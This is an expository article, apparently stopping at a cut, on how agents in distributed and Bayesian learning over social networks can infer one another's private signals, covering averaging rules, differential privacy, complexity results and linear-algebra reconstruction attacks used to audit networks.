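# Privacy disclosure in distributed learning over social networks

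## How agents learn by exchanging estimates, and who may be watching

Distributed learning over a social network lets many agents learn something together without pooling their data. Each agent is a person, device or institution at one node of the network, and holds a private signal, meaning data it has not shared with anyone. In every round, an agent shares its current estimate with its neighbours, then revises it using theirs. Suppliers can forecast demand this way without showing one another their order books, and economists use much the same mathematics to describe how opinions spread among acquaintances.

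An agent's reports depend on its private signal, so an observer who knows how agents compose their reports can often work out the signal. How much the observer recovers depends on the learning rule, the shape of the network and the observer's position in it. Agents can blur their reports with random noise, hide them under masks that cancel out, or encrypt them. These protections reduce accuracy, add communication or require agents to trust someone.

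### Averaging with fixed weights

The simplest thing to learn is an average. *Differentially Private Distributed Estimation and Learning* (Papachristou and Rahimian, 2023) considers n agents whose signals all come from one probability distribution with an unknown parameter. The group's best estimate is the average of the signals, or of a fixed function of them (the logarithm, for log-normal data), because no other unbiased estimate has a lower variance. One of the paper's applications is household electricity use, where an agent might want privacy because exact readings can show when someone is at home or that a family member is ill.

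Each agent i keeps a number x_i(t), its estimate after t rounds, and starts from its own signal. In every round it replaces that number with a weighted average of its own estimate and its neighbours' estimates. For all agents at once, the rule is

x(t+1) = W x(t).

The entry w_ij of the matrix W is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. It is zero unless i and j are neighbours or the same agent.

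For this rule to end at the plain average, W should be doubly stochastic, meaning that its weights are non-negative and every row and column adds up to one. The row condition makes each new estimate a weighted average of old ones, so the estimates draw together and, once equal, stay equal. The sum over all agents never changes, because the weights on each agent's current value total one down each column. *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms with Compressed Communication* (2019) gives a short proof that the average stays the same in every round. If the agents end up agreeing and their sum has not changed, they must agree on the average of the starting values.

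If the rows of the weight matrix sum to one but the columns do not, the agents would normally still agree, but on an average that favours those whose estimates the others weight most heavily. They would have to rescale their starting values to correct for this. Doubly stochastic weights, whose rows and columns both sum to one, give every agent a long-run weight of exactly 1/n, so no rescaling is needed, as *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Control* points out.

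In one example, four households form a ring. A and C each have B and D as neighbours, and A and C never talk to each other. Every household gives half the weight to its own estimate and a quarter to each neighbour's. Each household's signal is its daily electricity use in kilowatt-hours.

| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 44 |
| After round 1 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 44 |
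| After round 2 | 13 | 11.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 44 |

A's first update is ½ × 20 + ¼ × 12 + ¼ × 8 = 15, and its second is ½ × 15 + ¼ × 12 + ¼ × 10 = 13. The true average is 11. C's reading has no effect on A in round 1 but reaches it through B and D by round 2. A's estimate of 13 is then three eighths of its own reading, plus a quarter each of B's and D's and one eighth of C's. Anyone who knows W can compute these fractions in advance for any agent and any round t, since they are the entries of Wᵗ.

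The largest distance from the average shrinks from 9 to 4, then to 2, then to 1. After the first round it halves each time because β, the second-largest eigenvalue of this W in absolute value, is one half. The largest eigenvalue is always 1. Papachristou and Rahimian call β the "spectral gap", a name that other authors usually use for 1 − β. The number of rounds that agents need for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/log(1/β). Shrinking the disagreement a thousandfold takes about 10 rounds when β is 0.5 and nearly 700 when β is 0.99, a value typical of long chains, where information spreads slowly.

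Agents can often choose suitable weights without knowing the whole network. In one of Papachristou and Rahimian's recipes, two neighbours compare how many neighbours each has and weight each other by one divided by the larger number. Each agent gives the remaining weight to its own estimate. This recipe fails on the ring of four because each household would give ½ to each neighbour and nothing to itself. A and C would both move to 10 while B and D moved to 12, and the two pairs would then swap values for ever. This oscillation is caused by an eigenvalue of −1, which the convergence results exclude by assumption. Keeping half the weight for oneself, as in the table, removes that eigenvalue.

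Two variants matter later. *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* (2010) surveys pairwise gossip, in which only two neighbours average their values at a time. W therefore changes from round to round, but each matrix is still doubly stochastic, so the sum of the agents' values stays the same. In online learning, agents receive a new signal every round. In round t, they give the new signal weight 1/t and the network average of old estimates weight (t−1)/t, and the variance of their estimates falls in proportion to 1/t.

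Economists call averaging with fixed weights the DeGroot model and consider it a rule of thumb. A Bayesian agent instead works out what each message implies about everyone's signals, given everything it has heard so far. Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, note that such an agent has to know the whole graph and remember past messages, whereas a DeGroot agent needs only its own weights and the latest reports.

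### Who may be watching

A DeGroot agent can learn without knowing the graph, but it needs to know the graph to spy on other agents. Most of the literature therefore studies what an observer can infer when given more knowledge than an ordinary participant needs.

| Observer | What it sees | What researchers usually assume it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of the target | Every message the target sends it | The learning rule, the graph, the weights, its own signal |
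| Distant agent | Messages from its own neighbours only | The same |
| Colluding group | Everything that any member sees | The same, plus every member's signal |
| Outsider on the wires | Every message on every link | The learning rule, the graph and often the weights, but no signal of its own |

The first three are normally honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol and send truthful messages, but infer what they can from the messages they receive. This makes them impossible to detect from their behaviour.

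Under plain averaging, an agent's first message to its neighbours is its signal, so A reads B's 12 and D's 8 before any mixing takes place. Distance may not protect people, because although a distant agent sees only blends of signals, each blend is an equation whose coefficients the observer knows. El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) build their attack on this fact in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*.

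Their attack requires the observer to know both the graph and W. They argue that this often holds in practice, for instance within social networks, where people can see who is connected to whom. Assuming such a well-informed observer strengthens a proof that a protocol protects its users, but it limits a demonstrated attack to networks where the observer has that knowledge.

Colluders pool their messages and signals, and they can do so outside the network. El Mrini and colleagues, for example, allow attackers to share everything even where the graph has no link between them. A coalition usually needs no separate mathematical treatment, because one can merge its members into a single "super node" with all their links, as *Privacy-Preserved Average Consensus Algorithms with Edge-based Additive Perturbations* (2021) does.

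Cryptographers mostly assume that agents encrypt their links, so no outsider can listen in. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Processing* (2020) objects that encryption is computationally demanding and that an iterative algorithm must repeat it in every round. *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Average Consensus by Masking Reference Signals* therefore lets an eavesdropper tap all the links, and *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (Yu, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) lets the eavesdropper and the colluding agents work together. *A Weighted Gradient Tracking Privacy-Preserving Method for Distributed Optimization* (2025) assumes an even harsher case, in which all of an agent's neighbours are curious and collude with an eavesdropper. The analysis then reduces to one honest agent facing one attacker who reads everything.

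A case between encrypted links and fully open ones may be closer to real life. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) assumes that agents encrypt their messages, but that the observer knows which agents communicated and can read some of the messages. Other definitions assume a weaker observer. Pairwise network DP, for example, assigns a separate privacy loss to each pair of agents, assumes the observer doesn't know the pattern of contacts, and averages the loss over the observer's possible positions in the network. Two protocols with equally strong formal guarantees may therefore offer quite different protection.

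No protocol can prevent disclosure that follows from the answer itself. Suppose households A, B and D collude, and all four households learn that their exact average is 11. The total is then 44, and the colluders know they used 40 of it, so they can deduce that C used 4 even if every message was encrypted. Yu and colleagues use this unavoidable disclosure as their benchmark. It is what an observer could deduce from the correct output and the colluders' own inputs if a trusted party had done the whole computation in private. For some tasks, more disclosure becomes unavoidable when an eavesdropper joins the colluders. When agents compute a maximum, for example, the eavesdropper and colluders can together always find out which agent holds it.

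Researchers also disagree about what it means to stop an observer. *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Average Consensus by Masking Reference Signals* (2026) shows that an eavesdropper cannot uniquely identify an agent's data. This is a modest guarantee, because it holds even if an observer narrows C's reading down to 4.0 or 4.1. Yu and colleagues instead measure mutual information, the average amount that the observations reveal about a signal. This average can be small even if the observations reveal a lot about a few agents. Differential privacy bounds the worst case and has become the most common standard.

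### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a revision of their 2006 conference paper, start from the idea that changing one person's data should barely change what an observer is likely to see. Let M be a mechanism, meaning any procedure that turns data into an output with the help of random choices. M is ε-differentially private if, for every two adjacent inputs s and s′ and every set R of possible outputs,

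Pr(M(s) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(s′) ∈ R).

The bound holds in both directions because the two inputs are interchangeable. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0, the probability of each output is the same whatever the data, so the output is perfectly private but carries no information about the data. Plain averaging uses no randomness, so it does not satisfy the inequality for any finite ε.

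Suppose an observer thinks household C is equally likely to have used 4 or 5 kilowatt-hours, and C then releases one protected number. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, and the observer's confidence in either value can rise from 50 to at most 52.5 per cent. If ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, e^ε is 3 and the maximum is 75 per cent, a figure that *Lowering the cost of anonymization* also gives. At ε = 5 the maximum is above 99 per cent, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The bound holds whatever else the observer knows and however much computing power it has. Dwork and colleagues treat the choice of ε as a policy question that cannot be settled mathematically, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) has published guidelines to help organisations evaluate such guarantees.

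The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on which inputs count as "adjacent". In a database, two inputs are usually adjacent if they differ by one person's record. Papachristou and Rahimian, who protect signals in a network, call two signals adjacent if they differ by at most one unit. Larger differences get weaker protection, because the bound on the likelihood ratio is multiplied by e^ε for each extra unit. With ε = 0.5, an observer who initially thinks readings of 4 and 5 kilowatt-hours equally likely can reach at most 62 per cent confidence in either. If the choice is between 4 and 12, which are eight units apart, the ratio can be as large as e^4, or about 55, and confidence can reach 98 per cent. Interpreting a quoted ε therefore requires knowing the unit. An agent who wants the same ε to cover the whole range of plausible readings has to treat any two of them as adjacent and add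 more noise.

How much noise depends on sensitivity, written Δ: the most that the released quantity can change when the input moves to an adjacent one. The standard recipe adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical peak around zero with density

h(y) = (1/2b) × exp(−|y|/b), where b = Δ/ε.

The recipe works because moving this peak sideways by Δ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b), which is e^ε. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of publishing the average age of 10,000 people aged 0 to 100. One person can move that average by at most 100/10,000 = 0.01 years. With ε = 0.5, the scale b is 0.02, and the published average is within about 0.06 years of the true one 95 per cent of the time.

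That calculation assumes a curator who sees every age and adds noise once, to the total. Agents in a network usually have no such curator. Under local differential privacy, each agent randomises its own data before anyone else sees it. One person's reported age can vary by the full 100 years, so the noise scale rises from 0.02 to 200 for each report. Much of that noise averages out across 10,000 people, but the estimate is still less accurate than with a curator. In return, agents don't have to trust anyone with their raw data. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* notes that protection against an observer who sees all messages is equivalent to local differential privacy.

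Randomised response is an older method for yes-or-no data, proposed by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. The respondent flips a coin in private. On tails she answers truthfully. On heads she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Her answer is truthful three times in four. Someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say "yes" as someone whose true answer is no, so ε = ln 3. For any other budget, the respondent tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

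Anyone who says "yes" can still deny that it was their true answer, but the analyst can estimate the true share of "yes" answers by knowing how often the coin tosses produce a false one. If p is that share among 1,000 people, the expected number who say "yes" is 750p + 250(1 − p). If 400 people say "yes", setting the expected number equal to 400 gives a p of about 30 per cent.

None of this stops an observer from learning about the group and using that to draw conclusions about its members. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer may raise the premium, but it would have done so even if the smoker had stayed out of the study, so differential privacy does not count that as a leak. Similarly, anyone who learns that the street averages 11 kilowatt-hours will make a better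 guess about C, whether or not C takes part.

Some results use (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a looser definition that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Roughly, the guarantee may then fail with probability δ, and Fioretto and colleagues advise keeping δ far below one divided by the number of people. This version permits Gaussian noise, which gives more accurate results when agents release many numbers at once.

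When agents communicate repeatedly, their privacy budgets add up under the composition theorem. If an agent makes one release with budget ε₁ and another with budget ε₂ from the same data, using fresh randomness each time, the two together have budget ε₁ + ε₂. This remains true when the second release depends on the outcome of the first. A household that adds new noise to its reading before each of 20 reports, with ε = 0.5 for each, has a total budget of 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, this leaves hardly any protection.

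Under the post-processing theorem, later computation on a protected output causes no further privacy loss, provided that it does not use the raw data again. If the household adds noise to its reading once and feeds the noisy number into ordinary averaging, every later message is a computation on protected numbers. The household's budget therefore stays at 0.5 however many rounds follow, even against an outsider who reads the entire exchange. Papachristou and Rahimian protect signals this way when agents hold a fixed signal from the start. When agents must consult their data again in every round, as they do when training a shared model, the theorem no longer applies across rounds and the budgets add up.

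## What Bayesian agents can work out about one another's signals

A DeGroot agent averages the numbers it receives without considering where they came from, but a Bayesian agent has to consider their sources. Two of its neighbours may have listened to the same third person, whose signal it would otherwise count twice. Every participant in Bayesian learning therefore already makes the inferences an honest-but-curious observer would make, and learns as much about the others as any single participant could from the same messages.

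### Learning with Gaussian signals

Mossel and colleagues study N agents on a connected network who estimate an unknown number θ. Each agent v starts with a private signal S_v, which equals θ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Before seeing their signals, the agents consider every value of θ equally plausible. In every round, each agent tells its neighbours its posterior mean, its best estimate of θ given everything it has heard so far. All agents know the graph, remember every message and report truthfully.

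The ring of four households shows how this differs from plain averaging. A, B, C and D again start with readings of 20, 12, 4 and 8, which they now treat as noisy measurements of a typical household's use. They first announce these readings. In round 1, B averages its own reading with those of A and C and announces 12. A knows that this is the average of three readings and already knows two of them, so it can compute C's reading as 3 × 12 − 20 − 12 = 4, although A and C never talk to each other. In round 2, all four households announce the true average, 11. Under the fixed weights of the earlier example, A was still at 13 by then.

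Every announcement is a weighted sum of the signals, with weights that add up to one. This is true at the start, when agents announce their own signals. Suppose it is also true of everything that agent w has heard up to some round. List w's observations as r, and put the weights behind each observation in one row of a matrix Q, so that r = QS, where S lists all the signals. Each observation is then Gaussian with mean θ, and their covariance matrix is C = σ²QQᵀ. The best estimate of θ is

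γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + … , where γ = 1ᵀC⁻¹ / (1ᵀC⁻¹1)

and **1** is a column of ones. The weights γ also add up to one, so w's next announcement is again a weighted sum of signals with weights that total one. If an observation merely repeats a combination of others, w leaves it out, since C would otherwise have no inverse.

The weights depend on the graph and not on the signals, so anyone who knows the graph can compute in advance how every agent will weight every signal in every round. This takes one matrix inversion per agent per round, and each matrix needs at most N rows.

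The agents end up agreeing on the plain average of all N signals. Each agent gives its own signal a weight of at least 1/N, because no estimate made from the other N − 1 signals can have a variance below σ²/(N − 1). Once all agents hold the same estimate, each of the N weights in it is therefore at least 1/N, and since the weights add up to one, each is exactly 1/N.

The process takes at most 2ND rounds, where N is the number of signals and D is the diameter of the network, the number of links between the two agents furthest apart. An agent changes its estimate only when it hears something it could not have computed from earlier messages, which can happen at most N times. If an agent's estimate stays the same for 2D rounds, the process is over. Its neighbours have heard that estimate, so theirs must be at least as good. It has also heard theirs without improving its own, so theirs are no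 better. Only one estimate can be the best, so the agent and its neighbours must have the same one. The same reasoning then applies to the neighbours' neighbours, and extends to every agent within D rounds.

The bound is loose. It gives 16 rounds for the ring of four, which needs only two. Mossel and colleagues prove that D rounds are enough on trees and hypercubes. No method could be faster, because a signal needs D rounds to cross the network.

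### How much uncertainty remains

To measure privacy, Mossel and colleagues take the variance that remains in agent w's estimate of agent v's signal once learning has finished, and divide it by σ²:

Π_wv = Var(S_v | everything w has heard) / σ².

A value of 0 means that w knows the signal exactly, and 1 means that w has learned nothing about it. The value is always 0 for w's neighbours, because they announce their signals at the start. If household readings have a standard deviation of 6 kilowatt-hours, a value of ½ leaves w with a standard error of about 4.2 kilowatt-hours.

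In matrix form, Π_wv is the v-th diagonal entry of I − Qᵀ(QQᵀ)⁻¹Q. If we define the exposure of v to w as 1 − Π_wv, the exposures of all agents to w, including w's exposure to itself, add up to the number of independent observations that w has made. Ten independent observations might expose ten agents completely or a hundred agents by a tenth each, depending on how the observations combine the signals.

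The average itself reveals something about the agents' signals, so the natural benchmark is again a trusted party who announces only the average. An agent would then have two independent observations, its own signal and the average, and could deduce the total of the other N − 1 signals. Π would then be 1 − 1/(N − 1) for each of those signals.

Suppose the four households form a star, with B at the centre and A, C and D as leaves. B hears every reading at the start, while A hears only B's 12. B then announces the average, 11. A multiplies this by four and subtracts its own 20 and B's 12, which leaves 12 for C and D together, or 6 each on average. Later messages add no information. C's reading differs from the pair's average by half the difference between C's and D's readings, which A still doesn't know. This half-difference has variance σ²/2, so Π is ½. With the trusted party, Π would have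 been ⅔.

In the star, a leaf cannot work out another leaf's signal on its own, but the centre knows every signal. A and C can also work out D's reading if they collude. The measure assumes a single participant with no other information about the target, so it gives a much weaker guarantee than differential privacy, which these agents cannot offer because they add no noise.

In any tree, an observer can subtract what it already knows from a neighbour's announcement and isolate one new number per round. That number is the total for all agents who are exactly k links away in that neighbour's branch. If H is the set of those agents, each of them has

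Π = 1 − 1/|H|.

Distance protects an agent's signal only if other agents at the same distance in the same branch can hide it. In a tree where every agent has two children, each of the root's branches contains 16 agents at depth 5, so Π is about 0.94 for each of them. A chain is also a tree, but each branch contains only one agent at any given distance. Π is then 0 for every agent, so each agent eventually learns every signal, however far away the others are.

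Hypercubes offer more cover. An n-dimensional hypercube has 2ⁿ agents, each labelled with a string of n zeros and ones, and it links agents whose labels differ in one place. The number of agents at distance k is C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k places out of n. From each of its n neighbours, an observer can extract one sum of signals from agents at distance k. Each sum covers a different selection of those agents. The n sums are independent, and by symmetry they expose all the agents at that distance equally, so

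Π = 1 − n/C(n,k), for k from 1 to n − 1.

For n = 10, which gives a network of 1,024 agents, the values are as follows.

| Distance from the observer | Agents at each distance | Π |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.78 |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.92 |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Privacy is greatest for agents halfway across the network and then falls with distance. The ten agents at distance 9 have no privacy because the observer has ten equations for their ten unknown signals. The formula does not apply to the agent at the opposite corner, but the observer learns that agent's signal exactly because no one else is at distance 10. In small hypercubes, such as the ring of four (a two-dimensional hypercube) and the ordinary cube with eight agents, every agent learns every signal.

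Even in the large hypercube, an observer learns much more than the average of the agents' signals. It collects 91 independent equations about the other 1,023 agents, whereas the trusted party would have given it one. Most agents keep most of their privacy only because those equations involve so many agents.

### Why symmetry matters

An observer that gathers N linearly independent observations can work out every signal. If S is the vector of signals and r = QS is the vector of observations, then Q has an inverse and the observer can compute S = Q⁻¹r. This does not happen in trees and hypercubes, because many of the messages an agent receives overlap in predictable ways and add no new equations.

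Simulations by Mossel and colleagues suggest that this overlap is unusual. They generated networks whose only regularity was that every agent had the same number of neighbours, d. With N agents, learning always took N/d rounds, and every agent gained d independent observations in each round. If there are 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, an agent gets ten new equations in each of 100 rounds, or 1,000 equations for 1,000 unknown signals. The paper does not discuss what this implies for privacy, but if the pattern holds, every agent on such a network ends up knowing every signal.

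The protection in symmetric networks also appears fragile. In the researchers' simulations, swapping two or three pairs of links in a highly symmetric network was usually enough to slow learning to roughly the N/d rounds a random network needs. The simulations measured only the speed of learning, so the loss of privacy is an inference, though a plausible one because the extra rounds give each agent time to collect the missing equations. The paper describes these simulations only briefly and gives no sample sizes.

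Real social networks are rarely as regular as a hypercube, but parts of them can be symmetric. If two people have exactly the same contacts, swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so every other agent's estimate always gives their two signals equal weight. Someone who is not in contact with them can learn the sum of their signals but can never separate the two, however irregular the rest of the network is. This is why A cannot learn the individual signals of C and D in the star.

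Full rank guarantees disclosure only if agents calculate and communicate with unlimited precision. Mossel and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that it is arguably unrealistic. If agents rounded their estimates, small errors could grow as an observer solved hundreds of nearly redundant equations, so distant agents might keep some privacy.

### When agents announce probabilities

When the question is whether something is true, agents announce a probability instead of an estimate. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies two agents who share a prior but have different private signals. The agents take turns announcing their probability of some event. After each announcement, the listener rules out every signal that would have led the speaker to give a different number. If each agent has only finitely many possible signals, the two always agree after finitely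 many announcements.

The paper compares this indirect communication with direct communication, in which the agents share their information, and finds that the two can lead to different results. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Each says the probability is ½, whatever their own coin shows. They agree immediately but reveal nothing about their coins, although telling each other how the coins landed would have settled the question.

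This protection disappears if the coins are slightly biased. If each coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, someone who sees heads announces 0.51 and someone who sees tails announces 0.49, so the announcement reveals how the coin landed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that cases like the fair coins are rare. With probability 1, the agents reach in one step the belief they would have held after sharing their information directly, because different signals almost never lead to exactly the same probability. The announcements must be precise, though, because rounding 0.51 and 0.49 to the nearest tenth would hide the coin again.

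An agent can also reveal information by repeating itself. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs an exchange between two agents with five possible signals each. They take turns announcing a probability of ¼, twice each, and then both switch to ¾. The first announcement reveals nothing, since all five of the speaker's signals would have led to ¼. The reply rules out two of the second agent's signals, because either would have made that agent certain of the answer. Each further ¼ rules out two more signals. After the four announcements of ¼, the first agent knows the second agent's signal and moves to ¾, which reveals its own signal.

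To follow this reasoning, a listener needs to know which signals were possible and how likely each was. The 2023 paper also proves that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could come from two perfectly rational agents with suitable prior beliefs and signals. The only exception is a sequence in which one agent claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. An outsider who has the transcript but knows nothing about the possible signals therefore cannot reliably infer the agents' signals from it.

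In larger networks, agents again hear combinations of signals. In *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) consider agents trying to learn which of two states of the world is true. The strength of an agent's evidence is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable its signal is in one state than in the other. An agent's first announced belief reveals this ratio to its neighbours, and the ratio contains everything in the signal that bears on the question. Its second belief reflects the sum of its own ratio and its neighbours' ratios. A listener can subtract the ratios it already knows, but learns only the total of the rest.

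Such totals can reveal more than they would with Gaussian signals because the possible values are limited. If two agents each have a ratio of either +1 or −1, a total of +2 reveals both signals, while a total of 0 leaves two possibilities. If one agent's ratio is ±1 and the other's is ±2, the four possible totals are all different, so a listener can always work out both signals.

### Why hard inference does not guarantee privacy

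After the first two rounds, the announcements overlap in complicated ways. Hązła and colleagues describe a general method for interpreting them. An agent lists every possible combination of signals across the network, works out what its neighbours would have announced in each case, and rules out the combinations that don't match what it heard. With yes-or-no signals, there are about a million combinations for twenty agents and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

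A much faster method that works for all networks probably does not exist. The 2017 paper proves that the agents' problem is NP-hard, so solving it efficiently would make it possible to solve thousands of other problems efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The problem is already NP-hard by the third announcement, whether agents announce their full beliefs or only the state they consider more likely. Approximation doesn't help, because even telling whether an agent should be almost certain of one state or almost certain of the other is NP-hard.

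The proof for agents who announce only the likelier state encodes vertex cover, a known NP-hard problem, in a network. Some agents represent the points of a graph and hold yes-or-no signals. Other agents represent its lines, and each of these listens to the two points at its ends and announces "yes" if at least one has a "yes" signal. An observer who hears "yes" from every line knows that the points with "yes" signals touch all the lines. What the observer should believe then depends on the smallest number of points that can touch every line, and finding that number is the vertex cover problem.

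*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) strengthens the result by showing that choosing the more likely state is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computing exact beliefs is at least as hard as counting the solutions to certain logical puzzles.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that agents deep inside a complicated network are protected by the difficulty of the calculations needed to expose them. The 2017 paper notes that its proof applies only to specially built networks and to combinations of signals that occur with exponentially small probability. It leaves open whether the problem is hard for signals that agents are reasonably likely to receive.

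A privacy guarantee would need the calculations to be hard in typical cases. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains that cryptographers call a protocol secure only if every efficient attack has a very small chance of success. This requires problems that are hard on randomly chosen inputs, and nobody has shown that worst-case hardness implies that such problems exist. Even the conclusion that the calculations are infeasible in the worst case rests on the standard but unproved assumption that P and NP are different.

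The hardness results also show only that an agent may struggle to work out what to believe about the state of the world. A curious agent may want to learn just one person's signal, which can be easier. If that person is a neighbour with a yes-or-no signal, their first announcement reveals it on any network, including those used in the hardness proofs.

Honest agents must make the same inferences as curious ones to decide what to announce. If the calculations are too hard for an observer in some position, an honest agent in that position cannot follow the Bayesian rule either. The difficulty would therefore protect signals only if it also prevented agents from learning as the model assumes.

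On some networks the calculations are easy. Hązła and colleagues give an efficient method for networks in which each agent directly observes everyone who can influence it, even through others. The calculations also remain manageable if only a small, fixed number of others can influence each agent, however large the network grows. Gaussian agents need only matrix algebra on any network. DeGroot agents can learn without working out one another's signals, but an observer can still use their messages to set up equations for those signals.

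## Recovering signals from repeated averaging

When agents average with fixed weights W, each message gives an observer who knows W a linear equation in the starting signals. With enough independent equations, the observer can solve for the signals.

Suppose four agents on a path have signals 2, 5, 11 and 6. Each agent gives weight 1/3 to each neighbour and the rest to itself, which is 2/3 for the agents at the ends and 1/3 for the two in the middle. Agent 1, at one end, hears only from agent 2, whose first three messages are 5, 6 and 49/9.

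The first message is agent 2's signal. The second is the average of the signals of agents 1, 2 and 3, so agent 3's signal must be 3 × 6 − 2 − 5 = 11. The third is the average of the same three agents' estimates after round 1. Agent 1 knows that its own estimate was 3 and agent 2's was 6, so agent 3's was 3 × 49/9 − 3 − 6 = 22/3. That estimate is the average of the signals of agents 2, 3 and 4, so agent 4's signal is 22 − 5 − 11 = 6.

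Agent 1 now knows every signal, although its estimate has only reached 4 and the true average is 6. Averaging needs about 32 rounds to shrink the disagreement a thousandfold, because β is about 0.80 on this path. The agents could protect agent 4 by stopping after two messages, but their estimates would still be far from the true average. The same method works on longer paths and from any position, since each agent's sequence of estimates reveals the next agent's estimates.

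The result can be quite different in a star. Suppose the households form a star again, with B at the centre and a weight of ¼ on every link. B announces 12, and then 11 in every later round. A can work out that C and D used 12 kilowatt-hours between them, but B's announcements don't depend on how that total is split, so A can never work out how much each used.

The Bayesian star gave the same protection, but under repeated averaging the protection also depends on the weights. If B and D lower the weight on their link to ⅛, B announces 12, 11.5 and 11.375. A can reduce the last two messages to 2C + D = 16 and 12C + 7D = 104, whose only solution is C = 4 and D = 8.

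### The knowledge matrix

El Mrini and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure for any network and any group of attackers. The attackers build a knowledge matrix K with one column for each agent. They start with one row for each attacker's own signal, with a 1 in that attacker's column and zeros elsewhere. Then, for each round t from 0 onwards, they add row v of Wᵗ for every neighbour v. This row lists the weight of every signal in v's message. If X is the list of signals and Y is the list of numbers the attackers have seen, then KX = Y.

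For agent 1 on the path, the matrix and the observed numbers are as follows.

| What agent 1 sees | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own signal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| First message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second message | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 6 |
| Third message | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 49/9 |

The attackers then row-reduce K by adding and subtracting multiples of its rows until the first nonzero entry in each nonzero row is a 1 and the rest of that 1's column is zero. If a reduced row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the agent in the 1's column is reconstructible, and the attackers get its signal by applying the same steps to Y. On the path, all four rows end up in this form.

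In the star with equal weights, A's matrix reduces to a row for A, a row for B and a third row with a 1 under both C and D. A cannot reconstruct C or D individually, but the third row gives the equation C + D = 12. Because electricity use cannot be negative, A knows that neither household used more than 12. If the total had been zero, A would have known that both households used nothing.

K depends only on the network and its weights, and the private data appear only in Y, so anyone who knows W can list the reconstructible agents before anybody sends a message. El Mrini and colleagues suggest using this as an audit. An operator could build K for each agent, see whose signals that agent would learn, and change the links or weights before collecting any data. For Gaussian signals, the operator could also apply the earlier formula for Π to the independent rows of K to find how much uncertainty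 remains about the signals that nobody can reconstruct exactly.

Auditing for collusion takes more work, because each coalition has its own matrix. A network of 148 people contains 10,878 possible pairs of attackers and more than half a million possible trios. No known shortcut lets an operator judge a network by its shape, either. El Mrini and colleagues show a network of four agents in which only two are reconstructible by a given attacker. Adding a fifth agent in one place makes everyone reconstructible, but adding an agent can also sharply reduce the share of agents who are reconstructible.

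### How much attackers recover in practice

El Mrini and colleagues tested the attack on random networks and on Facebook friendship networks. In the random networks, every pair of agents had the same chance of a link. They varied that chance, the number of agents and the number of attackers (one to three), and averaged the results over 20 networks per setting. A single attacker could typically reconstruct many agents, well beyond its own neighbours. The fraction of agents reconstructed grew as the networks became better connected and as more attackers colluded. In a small worked example, two attackers with four neighbours between them needed three rounds of messages to reconstruct all but two agents.

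Each Facebook network consists of one user's friends and the friendships among them, without the user. These networks tend to split into communities, such as colleagues or old classmates. In most cases, an attacker could reconstruct the signals of the vast majority of its own community. It could also reconstruct those of some people in other communities, though much less often.

The attacker's position made a large difference. Attackers with a higher degree, meaning more neighbours, could generally reconstruct a larger share of agents. The rank correlation between degree and this share was 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings), both in random networks of 50 agents with about four neighbours each on average and in a Facebook network where each person played the attacker in turn. Betweenness, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest route between others, had correlations of 0.84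 and 0.66.

Attackers with a higher degree learn more partly because an attacker always learns its neighbours' signals. Each neighbour also gives the attacker another equation in every round, which helps it recover signals from more distant targets. The correlation shows which attackers learn the most, but not how much they learn. The Facebook figure comes from a single network.

The attacker was less likely to be able to reconstruct agents farther away. The rank correlation between an agent's distance from the attacker and whether the attacker could reconstruct it was −0.44 in the random networks and −0.51 in the Facebook network. These correlations are moderate, so an operator cannot assume that distant agents are safe.

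The attack is also quick. In an example with 50 agents scattered over a square and linked to those nearby, the attackers reconstructed no more agents after the eighth round. El Mrini and colleagues also extend the method to agents who train a shared model, where the unknowns change from round to round.

### The older question of observability

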